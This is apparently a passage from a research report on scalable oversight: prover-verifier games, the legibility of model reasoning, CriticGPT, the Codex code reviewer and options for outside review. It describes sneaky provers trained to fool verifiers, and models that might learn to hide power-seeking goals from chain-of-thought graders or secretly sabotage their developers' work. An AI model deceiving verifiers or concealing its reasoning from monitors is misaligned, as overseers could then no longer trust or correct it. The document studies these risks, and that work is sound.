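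Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style did not consistently help the model judges, and it made them worse on grade-school problems. The judges improved when another model first compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and marked the points of disagreement.

The way a solution is presented seems to affect how well people can check it. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 125 students to check ten solutions each in one of four formats, from plain text to an interactive graph with a node for each step. The reasoning was the same in every format. Students with the graph judged 85.6 percent of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5 percent for those with plain text.

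But nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90 percent and beaten every group. The better measure is how often students found the faulty step, which was 85.2 percent with the graph and 66.1 percent with plain text. The paper reports the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, error location and response time, which is probably a copying mistake. The graph still did better on both accuracy measures in the paper's separate comparisons between formats.

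The two studies are compatible, because an interactive graph is a bigger change than a tidier paragraph. Together they suggest that a small verifier may not reward a prover for changes that would help a person.

Other evidence comes from tests without human readers. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 models and gave progressively longer portions of them to two much weaker models, which tried to finish the problems. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked 11th for how much it helped the weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helping the weaker models, so accuracy and legibility don't have to conflict.

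The two weak models ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order. On competition math, models whose reasoning helped weak models finish a problem also tended to make errors that a weak model could flag without many false alarms. This relationship disappeared on graduate-level science questions once the team accounted for text length. Legibility can therefore carry over from one weak model to another, at least in math. Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, and they point out that legibility to people could differ.

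### Whether people can follow the reasoning of newer models

In OpenAI's game, the prover's reasoning and its solution were the same text. Newer models usually reason at length before writing a separate answer. Most companies show outsiders only a summary of that reasoning, so researchers mainly study open models.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how easily a person could follow five models' reasoning on hard questions. Average scores ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent. The team chose to score only reasoning that led to correct answers, and under its rating scale, confused or mistaken reasoning can count as legible if a reader can follow it. A text could therefore get the top score and still contain an error that people miss. The team checked the ratings by scrambling texts and removing steps,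 but did not test whether readers understood the texts.

The findings in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) are much less reassuring. GPT-4o graded the models' reasoning on difficult science questions. Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes produced nonsense, such as unrelated words in the middle of a chemistry argument, though the final answers were still readable.

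Part of that result came from faulty hosting. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's public code on DeepSeek-R1 hosted by a different company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no text scored above 5. R1 also answered more questions correctly. Jose accepted that bad setups had contaminated the results. The correction brings the R1 findings closer to those of Emmons and colleagues, but it doesn't settle the results for the other models.

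Levy and colleagues did test people, but on a different question. They removed one earlier sentence at a time from DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3's reasoning about grade-school problems and recorded whether the model then wrote a different next step. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences changed the next step when removed. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

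This is strong evidence that people misread how a model uses its own text, but weak evidence about whether they can check a solution. A rater can add up the weights of the animals in the container without knowing which sentence led the model to 260 pounds.

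## What outside researchers found when they ran the game

Two outside groups have trained language models on versions of the prover-verifier game and released their code. Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, rebuilt the math game with small open models and changed it to avoid the legibility tax. Hammond and Adam-Day, at Oxford, let the verifier question the prover and tried this on computer code. Neither group tested whether people could check the output.

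### One model to solve, another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues proposed using one model to solve a problem and another to explain the solution, partly to preserve accuracy. They also worried that training pressure on a model's reasoning could encourage it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee carried out the proposal in a paper from February 2026, which they revised in June. Their *decoupled prover-verifier game* works as follows:

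1. Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, trains on about 8,000 grade-school math problems and earns a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. This model is the solver, and it doesn't change after this step.
2. A second copy of Llama-2-7b-chat, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.
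3. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, trains as the verifier on translations for another 8,000 problems.
4. The translator trains to convince this verifier in both roles. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat for eight rounds, and both models restart from their original weights each time.

Under Kim and Lee's definition, completeness requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound. This doesn't guarantee correct answers. When the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps its answer has to argue for the wrong answer, and the verifier has to reject it.

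The training reward handles this case awkwardly. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the software rescales their verifier scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the solver was right, a faithful translation with a positive score earns that score. If the solver was wrong, it earns the negative of that score, which discourages very convincing defenses of wrong answers. But any translation with a score of zero or below earns −2, while a convincing defense of a wrong answer never earns less than about −1.7, because that is the limit with four versions. An unconvincing defense therefore always earns less than a convincing one, although it would mislead a reader less.

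| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of OpenAI's game | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee put the solver's final answer in the translator's prompt and tell the translator to end with it. The translator kept that answer on 99.8 percent of the test problems, so it lost almost none of the solver's accuracy, but it only had to copy the answer to do this. Its explanations can still be hard to check. The more important question is whether a verifier or a person can tell the correct translations from the 43 percent that are wrong. Kim and Lee don't report the verifier's accuracy on the test problems, and they ran no human test.

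One of their samples shows why a human test would be useful. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator took five wordy steps, including the final addition. After eight rounds, it wrote only that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gave the answer, 168, without showing the addition.

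The trained version leaves out the addition of 42 and 126. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps and gives 126 as the answer. Kim and Lee note that faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, but the step missing here separates the right answer from the wrong one.

### Whether the 22.3 percent replicates the legibility tax

In Kim and Lee's version of the original game, the prover was 34.7 percentage points less accurate than their solver, while OpenAI's prover was about 20 points less accurate than its correctness-only model. Kim and Lee's prover kept 27 percent of the accuracy gained by training for correctness alone, and OpenAI's kept about half. The two results agree in direction, but several differences between the experiments make the size of Kim and Lee's loss hard to interpret.

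Kim and Lee list most of these differences. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and rescaled the verifier's scores, because training was too slow otherwise. They also used different models, their own prompts, a different loss for the verifier and a training algorithm simpler than PPO. In round 4, the sneaky prover still had not caught up with the helpful one after eight passes through the data, so they stopped there. The decoupled version ran for eight rounds.

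The starting model was also much weaker. If it solves 9.6 percent of problems, a batch of four attempts contains a correct one at most a third of the time. The solver can learn from any correct attempt, but the SRC reward penalizes a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average. A weak prover may therefore learn little from its rare correct answers. OpenAI's prover probably started at around 40 percent, so it would have had this problem less often.

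Kim and Lee suggest that their prover also lost accuracy because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. An outsider could test this by giving the prover a scratchpad hidden from the verifier. If accuracy then rose close to the solver's 57 percent, the loss would come mainly from combining reasoning and explanation in one text. If it stayed near 22 percent, the likelier causes would be sharing weights with the sneaky role or training for less time in the helpful role.

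The choice of test problems matters little, since 1,024 problems give a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Differences between training runs could matter more, but the paper reports no repeat runs. It also doesn't state which saved version of the prover scored 22.3 percent. The helpful prover's accuracy fell late in a round, as in OpenAI's experiments, so an earlier version might have scored higher.

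### How close the two models were in compute

Kim and Lee's verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, has about a fifth as many parameters as their prover, Llama 2 7B, but it was trained on much more text. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six operations per parameter per token. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 2 trillion training tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, which gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2-1.5B, which gives 6.3 × 10²² operations.

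The verifier therefore had about three-quarters of the prover's compute. In OpenAI's main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, and OpenAI's training was stable at ratios up to about a sixtieth. The table applies the same estimate to other pairs of models from the two reports.

| Verifier | Prover | Verifier's compute relative to the prover's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Llama 2 7B | 3/4 |
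| Qwen2-0.5B | Llama 2 7B | 3/7 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Llama 2 70B | 1/23 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-72B | 1/48 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-72B | 1/84 |

Kim and Lee tried the second pair in a preliminary experiment and saw limited improvement in legibility. Only the last pair falls within OpenAI's stable range. The smallest verifier may be less capable than these ratios suggest, because Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens but found that expanding the training text from 7 to 12 trillion brought no significant improvement.

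Test scores also suggest that the verifier wasn't the weaker model. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, the verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, scored 58.5 percent before any further training, and the solver, Llama 2 7B, scored 14.6 percent. After training, the solver scored 57.0 percent on an enlarged version of the set. The comparison is rough, but the verifier could probably solve about as many problems as the trained solver.

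This weakens the experiment as a test of scalable oversight, where the verifier is supposed to need the prover's help. A verifier that can solve the problem itself may compare answers and ignore the explanation. It would then not lower its score for the missing addition in the library example. Whether this happened is unknown, but an outsider could check by showing the verifier only the final answers. If its accuracy barely changed, the explanations had little effect on its accuracy in the original experiment.

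But Kim and Lee's run didn't reproduce the failure OpenAI saw with equally large models. Their sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier became more robust. Llama and Qwen come from different companies and were trained on different data, so the verifier's mistakes may have been harder for the translator to predict than a GPT-4 verifier's would be for a GPT-4 prover.

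### Letting the verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the single-message format of OpenAI's game limits what a verifier can establish. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they compare it with formats that allow a longer exchange:

| Format | Provers | How it works | What an ideal version could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, from the 2021 game | 1 | Prover sends a message and the verifier decides | Claims with a short proof |
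| Debate | 2 | Provers argue against each other over several rounds | Anything a computer could settle with limited memory and unlimited time |
| Neural interactive proof (NIP) | 1 | Verifier questions the prover over several rounds | The same as debate |
| Multi-prover NIP | 2 | Verifier questions two provers that can't talk to each other | Even some claims whose full proofs are too long to read |

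Questioning two provers separately helps because the verifier can compare their answers, as a detective does with suspects in different rooms. Hammond and Adam-Day also designed zero-knowledge versions, in which the verifier learns only whether a claim is true. This could let a company prove a claim about its model's output without revealing information that would help others copy the model.

The last column describes ideal algorithms, not neural networks. To bring training closer to the theory, Hammond and Adam-Day judge the verifier by its worst case instead of its average. Suppose the verifier's highest chance of rejecting any correct program is 10 percent, and its highest chance of accepting any faulty one is 30 percent. The verifier's loss is the sum, 0.4, and the prover's loss is the first minus the second, −0.2. Both sides gain when the verifier accepts correct programs, but only the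 prover gains when the verifier accepts faulty ones. With these losses, valid proof systems correspond to approximate equilibria in which the verifier moves first.

#### The code experiment

Hammond and Adam-Day tested the formats on Python programming challenges. They took two human-written solutions per challenge and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. They kept the altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o then acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its description.

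The researchers trained both models through eight rounds of expert iteration, a method that collects conversations, selects those with good outcomes and trains the models to imitate them. Following Kirchner and colleagues, they restarted the models each round and trained them on the conversations from all earlier rounds.

Every format improved accuracy modestly over a verifier trained alone. The single-prover and multi-prover NIP formats gained the most, around 11 percent. The researchers also ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. A verifier that made independent mistakes 30 percent of the time would almost never misjudge the same program ten times in a row, so this count measures consistent errors. Most formats produced far fewer of these errors than the verifier alone, and the multi-prover format produced the fewest.

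Part of the 11 percent gain may come from a weak baseline. The solo verifier started out rejecting too many programs. Training made this worse because it kept only conversations that ended in a correct verdict, so the verifier saw many correct rejections and few correct acceptances. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers, the solo verifier became much more accurate, but the effect on the other formats' average accuracy was small and mixed. The change also improved every format on the measure of repeated mistakes, especially debate.

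The experiment supports the idea that a weaker model can judge code better with help from a stronger one. It doesn't test OpenAI's main claims, because the prover discussed human-written programs instead of writing its own solutions, so there was no legibility tax to measure. The compute ratio is also unknown, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

In a smaller experiment, the models had to decide whether two networks of about ten points had the same structure, and the researchers controlled how much of the task the verifier could do alone. Interaction helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the task alone but could learn to solve it with the prover. This fits OpenAI's finding that the verifier can be too small or too large, and is another reason to doubt that Qwen2-1.5B was a suitable verifier for Llama 2 7B.

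The published codebase lets other researchers define new formats and test them on new tasks. Hammond and Adam-Day write in their conference slides that training algorithms still need much improvement and that they plan to test the effects of scale, among other things.

### Related methods with other verifiers

Other projects use only parts of the game. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained a model to insert errors, against a critic that looks for them, but they didn't train a helpful prover to write clearer solutions. Some projects use a fixed verifier instead of a trained one, so they don't need to make the verifier robust over many rounds.

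*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) does this for code. One part of the system proposes formal specifications, which are exact descriptions of what a program must do. A model then writes programs to meet them, along with the proof steps that a checking tool called Verus needs. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification, so a sneaky prover cannot exploit the verifier.

The specification can still be wrong. In the "/safedir" example, a specification that only required a file's path to start with "/safedir" would let the faulty program pass with a valid proof. A person would have to notice the mistake, and a machine-checkable proof doesn't necessarily make that easier.

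*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that prover-verifier games in machine learning have mainly been used to train models. It contrasts them with Amit and colleagues' self-proving models, in which a fixed verifier questions the model about every answer it gives in use. The verifier must reject wrong answers from any prover, while the model only has to convince it often on typical problems. This guarantee against wrong answers is stronger than any that OpenAI's learned verifier offers, but someone has to design a suitable verifier by hand for each kind of problem.

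### What the paper alone made possible

Kim and Lee's work is the clearest example of what outsiders could do with only the 2024 paper. They took the round structure, the division of the problems, the two roles, the best-performing reward and the early-stopping rule from it, and adapted the proof of the theorem to their new game. But when training proved too slow, they couldn't tell whether their models or their settings were the cause, because they had no reference run for comparison.

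Hammond and Adam-Day had more to work with than the paper. OpenAI gave them a grant from its superalignment program and credits for using its models, and they thank Kirchner and McAleese for discussions. Their results are therefore weaker evidence that publication alone is enough.

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no outside run of the full game with a verifier at a thousandth of the prover's compute. The search may have missed one, but the main claims appear untested at that ratio:

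| Claim in the 2024 paper | Closest outside result |
|---|---|
| Verifiers become harder to fool over the rounds | Kim and Lee saw this between rounds 1 and 2, with a verifier at about 3/4 of the prover's compute |
| Checkable solutions cost accuracy | Kim and Lee's 22.3 against 57.0 percent, at the same ratio |
| The SRC reward works better than CGC | None, since Kim and Lee used only a version of SRC |
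| People find the helpful prover's solutions easier to check | None |
| People find later sneaky solutions harder to reject | None |

Outside researchers can get closer to the original ratio with existing models. With Qwen2-72B as the prover and Qwen2-0.5B as the verifier, the verifier would have 1/84 of the prover's compute. The grade-school problems in GSM8K would be too easy for this pair, because Qwen2-72B already solves 89.5 percent of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2-72B solves 51.1 percent and Qwen2-0.5B solves 10.7 percent, so the prover has room to improve and the verifier could benefit from its help.

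To get the verifier down to a thousandth of Qwen2-72B's training compute, a lab could train its own. That would allow about 3 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on roughly 340 billion tokens. At the rate Touvron and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B, this would take about 6,600 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or five weeks on eight. Reinforcement learning on the 72-billion-parameter prover would take additional compute, and a verifier this small might be too weak to judge competition math at all.

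## Ways to give outsiders access short of full release

A clearly described method may be all that outsiders need, because models soon become outdated. Seventeen months after OpenAI announced CriticGPT, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that it had not been suitable for deployment, and anyone can now download a stronger model than GPT-4. Researchers who rebuild a method with a current model also learn whether it works outside the company that invented it, which they could not learn from the original files. Kim and Lee adapted the prover-verifier game from the paper alone. Preparing old data for release also takes staff time that a lab could use for its next experiment.

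Others hold that nobody can properly check a claim without the data and models behind it. When a replication fails, outsiders can't tell whether the claim was wrong or their own materials were too different. Mistakes are often in details that researchers didn't think worth mentioning in the paper. Chandna and colleagues found the shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment only because they had the code. McAleese and colleagues themselves call dataset releases very valuable, citing GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. For some risks, even being able to run the model may not be enough. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for behavior such as deception need access to a model's inner workings.

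A lab may still have good reasons to keep its files private. People paste their employers' code, customers' names and even passwords into chatbots, and deleting the names doesn't always hide where a program came from. Ratings by experienced programmers are expensive, and a competitor could train on them as soon as they were released. Attackers can also use a critic to find bugs. Since a lab can't take back files once strangers have downloaded them, it may prefer to release less at first and publish more later.

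Each of these positions is right about some parts of a study and wrong about others. A model becomes less useful as a tool as it ages, but a verdict someone gave on a math solution in 2024 is still equally good evidence. An outdated model is also worth less to competitors, which weakens the commercial case for secrecy. Outsiders can check some claims without the full data. For example, anyone with the individual ratings could recompute CriticGPT's win rates without seeing the programs.

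### Whether misuse justified withholding CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues describe strong bug detection as potentially dual-use, meaning that it can help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker with a program's source code and a good critic could find security holes that they would otherwise miss. But the researchers also say that CriticGPT had not improved bug detection enough to change the cybersecurity landscape. By their account, then, the risk of misuse was too small to justify withholding CriticGPT.

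That was a judgment, since the team reports no experiment on finding exploitable holes. One of their results is evidence against it. If critic training improves bug-finding as much as a 30-fold increase in pretraining compute, it gives an attacker a large improvement for little compute. But that estimate is for bugs that contractors inserted into short programs. CriticGPT couldn't look at other files, and serious security holes often depend on how distant parts of a large program interact. Attackers in 2024 could also use ordinary ChatGPT, which caught many of the same inserted bugs. An attacker today would have little reason to choose CriticGPT over a current open model.

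The misuse argument is stronger for newer reviewers that can search a whole codebase and run programs. A company can cut off a customer who abuses a reviewer on its servers, but it can't do this once someone has downloaded the weights. This is a good reason to host the model instead of releasing it. The raters' scores and the guidance they received would hardly help anyone break into a computer, so the risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding them.

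Although OpenAI trained the sneaky prover to mislead, its known output consists of wrong answers to grade-school math problems, and Kirchner and colleagues have already published the prompt that produces them. Releasing a file of its solutions would not help anyone study or build more general deception, though releasing the weights conceivably could.

### What outsiders can learn from the Codex reviewer

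Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Customers can ask for a review by commenting "@codex review" on a pull request on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside ones a day.

Authors change their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36 percent of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46 percent of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53 percent of comments on pull requests written by people.

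The 36 percent is a share of pull requests and the 46 percent is a share of comments. If no pull request had more than one comment, multiplying the two gives the share of pull requests that changed, 17 percent. Otherwise, the product doesn't measure that share. OpenAI does not say how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests, so it's unclear whether it comments on Codex's more or less often.

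The gap between 46 and 53 percent has several possible explanations. The reviewer and the code generator use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems. People may also care less about code they didn't write, or give Codex different kinds of tasks. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but they acknowledge that the samples may differ. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found more bugs in human-written code. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation.

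A code change is only a rough sign that a comment was right. An author may accept a false complaint because the fix looks harmless, or put off acting on a correct one. Trębacz explains in a talk that even experienced engineers hired to judge the comments struggled to assess code they weren't responsible for. More than once, Trębacz dismissed a Codex comment and found after an hour's work that it was correct.

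#### When a comment is worth making

CriticGPT's developers did not know how to balance missed bugs against false complaints. For the Codex reviewer, OpenAI uses a rule based on expected costs. A comment is worth making if

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

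p = (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a bug would take an hour to track down later, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does damage equal to 10 minutes of work. The break-even point is (5 + 10) / (60 + 10), or about 21 percent, so the reviewer should speak up even if the comment is probably wrong. If the comment would save only 6 minutes, the reviewer has to be 94 percent sure. If it would save 2 minutes, the break-even point is above 100 percent, so the comment isn't worth making even when it's certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

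The rule produces odd results for bugs that would take up a lot of time. If a security hole would take up 50 hours, the break-even point is 0.5 percent, and a reviewer that commented at that probability would be wrong 199 times out of 200. Developers would soon stop reading its comments. The estimated harm of a false alarm therefore has to include lost trust, which probably grows as false alarms pile up. For this reason, OpenAI prefers to miss some bugs.

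#### What customers can't see

During training, OpenAI uses other automatic checks to reward or penalize the code a model writes. No developer has to read the problems these checks flag, so V can be close to zero. If a false alarm then wastes the equivalent of 1 minute, the break-even point for the one-hour bug falls from 21 percent to less than 2 percent. Trębacz and colleagues accept that these training-time reward models are over-sensitive. They also give the models extra information about the task, which a reviewer of real code wouldn't have.

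Customers can't use these reward models, and tests of the public reviewer reveal little about them. This matters because CriticGPT was meant to improve training. Someone could show that the Codex reviewer rarely raises false alarms without learning how often OpenAI's training penalizes correct code. Customers also can't see the reviewer's training data or the instructions OpenAI gave the engineers who judged its comments.

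Outside researchers can still test a good deal with only ordinary access from OpenAI. Customers can tell the reviewer how cautious to be, so a researcher could plant bugs in some programs, leave others correct, and measure missed bugs and false alarms at several settings. The researcher could then show the reviewer's comments to one group of people but not another, and compare how accurately each group judges the programs. This would test the central idea of CriticGPT with a much stronger critic.

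So far, outside researchers have mainly studied what AI reviewers leave behind on public projects. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on popular Python projects. Developers marked 54.8 percent of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, compared with 72.9 percent of GitHub Copilot's and 67.2 percent of Cursor's.

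The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's 52.7 percent, but the two measure different things. Developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, or fix the problem and forget to mark it. Among 76 unresolved Codex comments with replies, Cynthia and colleagues found that developers had accepted 17, rejected 12 as incorrect, and rejected 9 because the code was intentional.

The product ranking doesn't show that Codex is the worst reviewer either. Eighty-nine percent of its resolved comments were about code that didn't work properly, compared with 18 percent of Copilot's. Copilot made many more suggestions about documentation and alternative approaches, which may be easier to accept.

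Studies of other tools are less favorable to AI reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' responses to 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of the comments and rejected 56.3 percent. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 300 open-source projects and found that people's reviews of human-written code led to related changes more often than conversations involving AI agents did.

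Public traces also let researchers compare how one reviewer treats code from different sources. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), 35 percent of CodeRabbit's comments on code by Claude Code suggested reorganizing it, compared with 10.5 percent of its comments on Copilot's code. The agents worked on different projects, so the difference could come from the tasks. A controlled test would give every agent the same task.

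### Comparing the options

Of these options, only product access is already available to anyone who wants it. The lab would have to decide to offer the others.

| Option | What outsiders could test | What they still couldn't test | Main obstacle for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product access | Whether a current reviewer finds bugs and helps people judge code | The 2024 results, or the critics used in training | None, if the product exists |
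| Dataset rebuilt on public prompts | Whether the paper's comparisons hold on new programs | The exact published figures | Contractors' time |
| Random samples of critiques or sneaky solutions | How often critiques are false, and whether people reject the solutions | Behavior on new problems | Privacy, for critiques of users' code |
| Anonymized ratings | Averages, margins of error and the effect of excluding raters | Whether a reported bug was real | Raters' privacy |
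| Hosted models | False alarms on correct programs, and behavior on new problems | Effects of the training data | Upkeep and supervision |
| Outside review of internal evidence | Whether unpublished figures support a claim | Anything the reviewer can't see or report | Staff time and confidentiality |
| Full release | Nearly all of the above, plus further training | Effects on ChatGPT itself | Privacy, competition and no way to recall the files |

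#### A dataset rebuilt on public prompts

A lab that can't release users' questions can run the same process on public ones. Its contractors already know how to insert bugs and rate critiques, and the lab can publish all the steps because none of them involve user data. If inserting a bug takes as long as writing a critique, 500 programs would need about 420 hours of work, plus the time to compare the critiques.

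A set of 500 is too small to train a competitor's critic from scratch, but more than enough to detect a 60 percent win rate, which takes about 200 independent comparisons. It would also include rankings by experienced programmers who knew where the bugs were, which public data still lacks. The results might differ from the 2024 figures because public prompts tend to be tidier than real ones. To measure the difference, the lab could run the same critics on both sets and publish the averages for each.

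#### Samples of critiques and sneaky solutions

The CriticGPT paper's three sample critiques show the format and some typical faults. McAleese and colleagues warn that at least one comment in the second sample reports a hallucinated bug, though they don't say which. Readers can't estimate how common such mistakes are from samples the authors chose.

The lab could release a random sample of critiques. With 100 critiques, outside programmers could estimate the share containing a hallucinated bug to within about 10 percentage points, and with 400 to within about 5. Because the critiques quote the code, the lab would have to draw the sample from public prompts or remove private material before release. It could feasibly remove that material by hand for 100 programs, but not for 13,000.

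Random samples would be even more useful for the prover-verifier game. A few hundred sneaky solutions from an early and a late round would let outsiders repeat OpenAI's flawed pilot study with new raters, who would see the solutions in random order. Privacy is not an obstacle, since none of the problems came from users. If the lab included the verifier's scores, outsiders could also measure how often people and the verifier wrongly accept the same solutions.

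#### Anonymized ratings

The easiest useful release is a spreadsheet with one row per judgment. For the prover-verifier study, each row would list a rater code, the problem, the model and training round, the verdict, the correct answer and the time taken. Outsiders could check whether raters became better at rejecting wrong solutions or just accepted more solutions, right or wrong. They could also add back the four excluded raters and see how the results change.

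For CriticGPT, the lab could release the scores without the programs and critiques. Outsiders could then recompute the win rates and see whether a few contractors or programs account for much of the difference. They couldn't tell whether the raters were right, because checking a claim about a bug requires seeing the code.

Replacing raters' names with codes doesn't fully protect them if the pool is small and someone knows who worked on which day. The lab can reduce this risk by leaving out dates and rounding times. None of this data would be much use to a competitor.

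#### Hosted models

A lab can also keep a model on its own computers and let researchers send it requests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version and to a version called "railfree", which presumably had fewer safety restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.

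The same arrangement would let outsiders test CriticGPT on correct programs, which the main results left out. With access to the reward model's scores, they could vary the search bonus and plot missed bugs against false claims. They could also train a new sneaky prover against OpenAI's verifier, using only the scores the verifier returns, and see whether the verifier can resist being fooled for more than 8,000 steps.

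Hosted access comes with conditions, and it can end. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. A lab may also switch off an old model when it no longer wants to pay for the hardware, and then nobody can repeat the tests. A 2024 critic contains few secrets by now, so a lab could reasonably drop the approval requirement. It could also promise to keep the model running for a fixed period.

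### Outside review of internal evidence

A developer can show a few outsiders evidence that is too sensitive to publish. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is a good example of what such a review can achieve. OpenAI had discovered that, during part of the training of some recent models, the AI graders scoring the models' work could also read the models' chains of thought. If graders penalize what a model writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions, which makes them harder for people to notice.

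OpenAI investigated, concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm, and showed Redwood a draft of its report. It had two main pieces of evidence:

- Access to the chain of thought had no measurable effect on the graders' scores.
- A test of how well the models' reasoning reveals their behavior gave steady results over the affected part of training.

Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra worry that the mistake had caused.

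The remaining worry is about effects too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of its chains of thought, and a grader that marks it down only in those cases. The faulty grader scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would affect 15 attempts in a million. Redwood's own figure is ten times too high, which readers can catch because the review includes the calculation. In a large enough training run, even such rare penalties might teach the model to stop mentioning those goals.

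Whether this is plausible depends on how much training the model had. OpenAI left the amount out of the report because it is commercially sensitive, and Redwood calls it the most important missing fact. OpenAI's staff also told Redwood that they thought the imagined case was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. On other points, the review led to more disclosure. Redwood complained in its first draft that information was missing, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

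Redwood says its verdict on OpenAI's report depends on how readers treat the remaining gaps. It finds the report very reasonable if readers assume the best about what is missing, somewhat weaker if they ignore every claim without published support, and not convincing at all if they assume OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade them.

The CriticGPT paper doesn't give the share of supposedly flawless answers that CriticGPT flagged, so readers can't tell whether it exposes more problems than a second rater would. An outside reviewer could settle this by getting the figure from OpenAI, and publishing it would reveal nothing about any user.

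A review can also establish whether a company has good reason to withhold material from the public. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR saw the material that Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged that the removals were, on balance, justified. METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about its training methods.

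But a review doesn't produce data that others can build on, and readers have to trust the reviewer's opinion. Companies usually choose who reviews them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", an outsider working inside the company, is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group.

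OpenAI announced agreements with four such evaluators on November 16, 2026, and the one with Apollo Research is the best documented. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. That last condition is worth copying because it helps readers judge how much weight to give what remains.

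The scope of these reviews is still in dispute. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of many review teams and decides which employees they can talk to. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's Alex Meinke complained in early December that OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

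Much of this conflict arises because the evaluators want to see OpenAI's newest and most valuable work. A review of the two 2024 papers would be far easier to arrange because it would involve few current secrets. One or two researchers could spend a week with the ratings, settings and training logs.

### Matching the release to the reason

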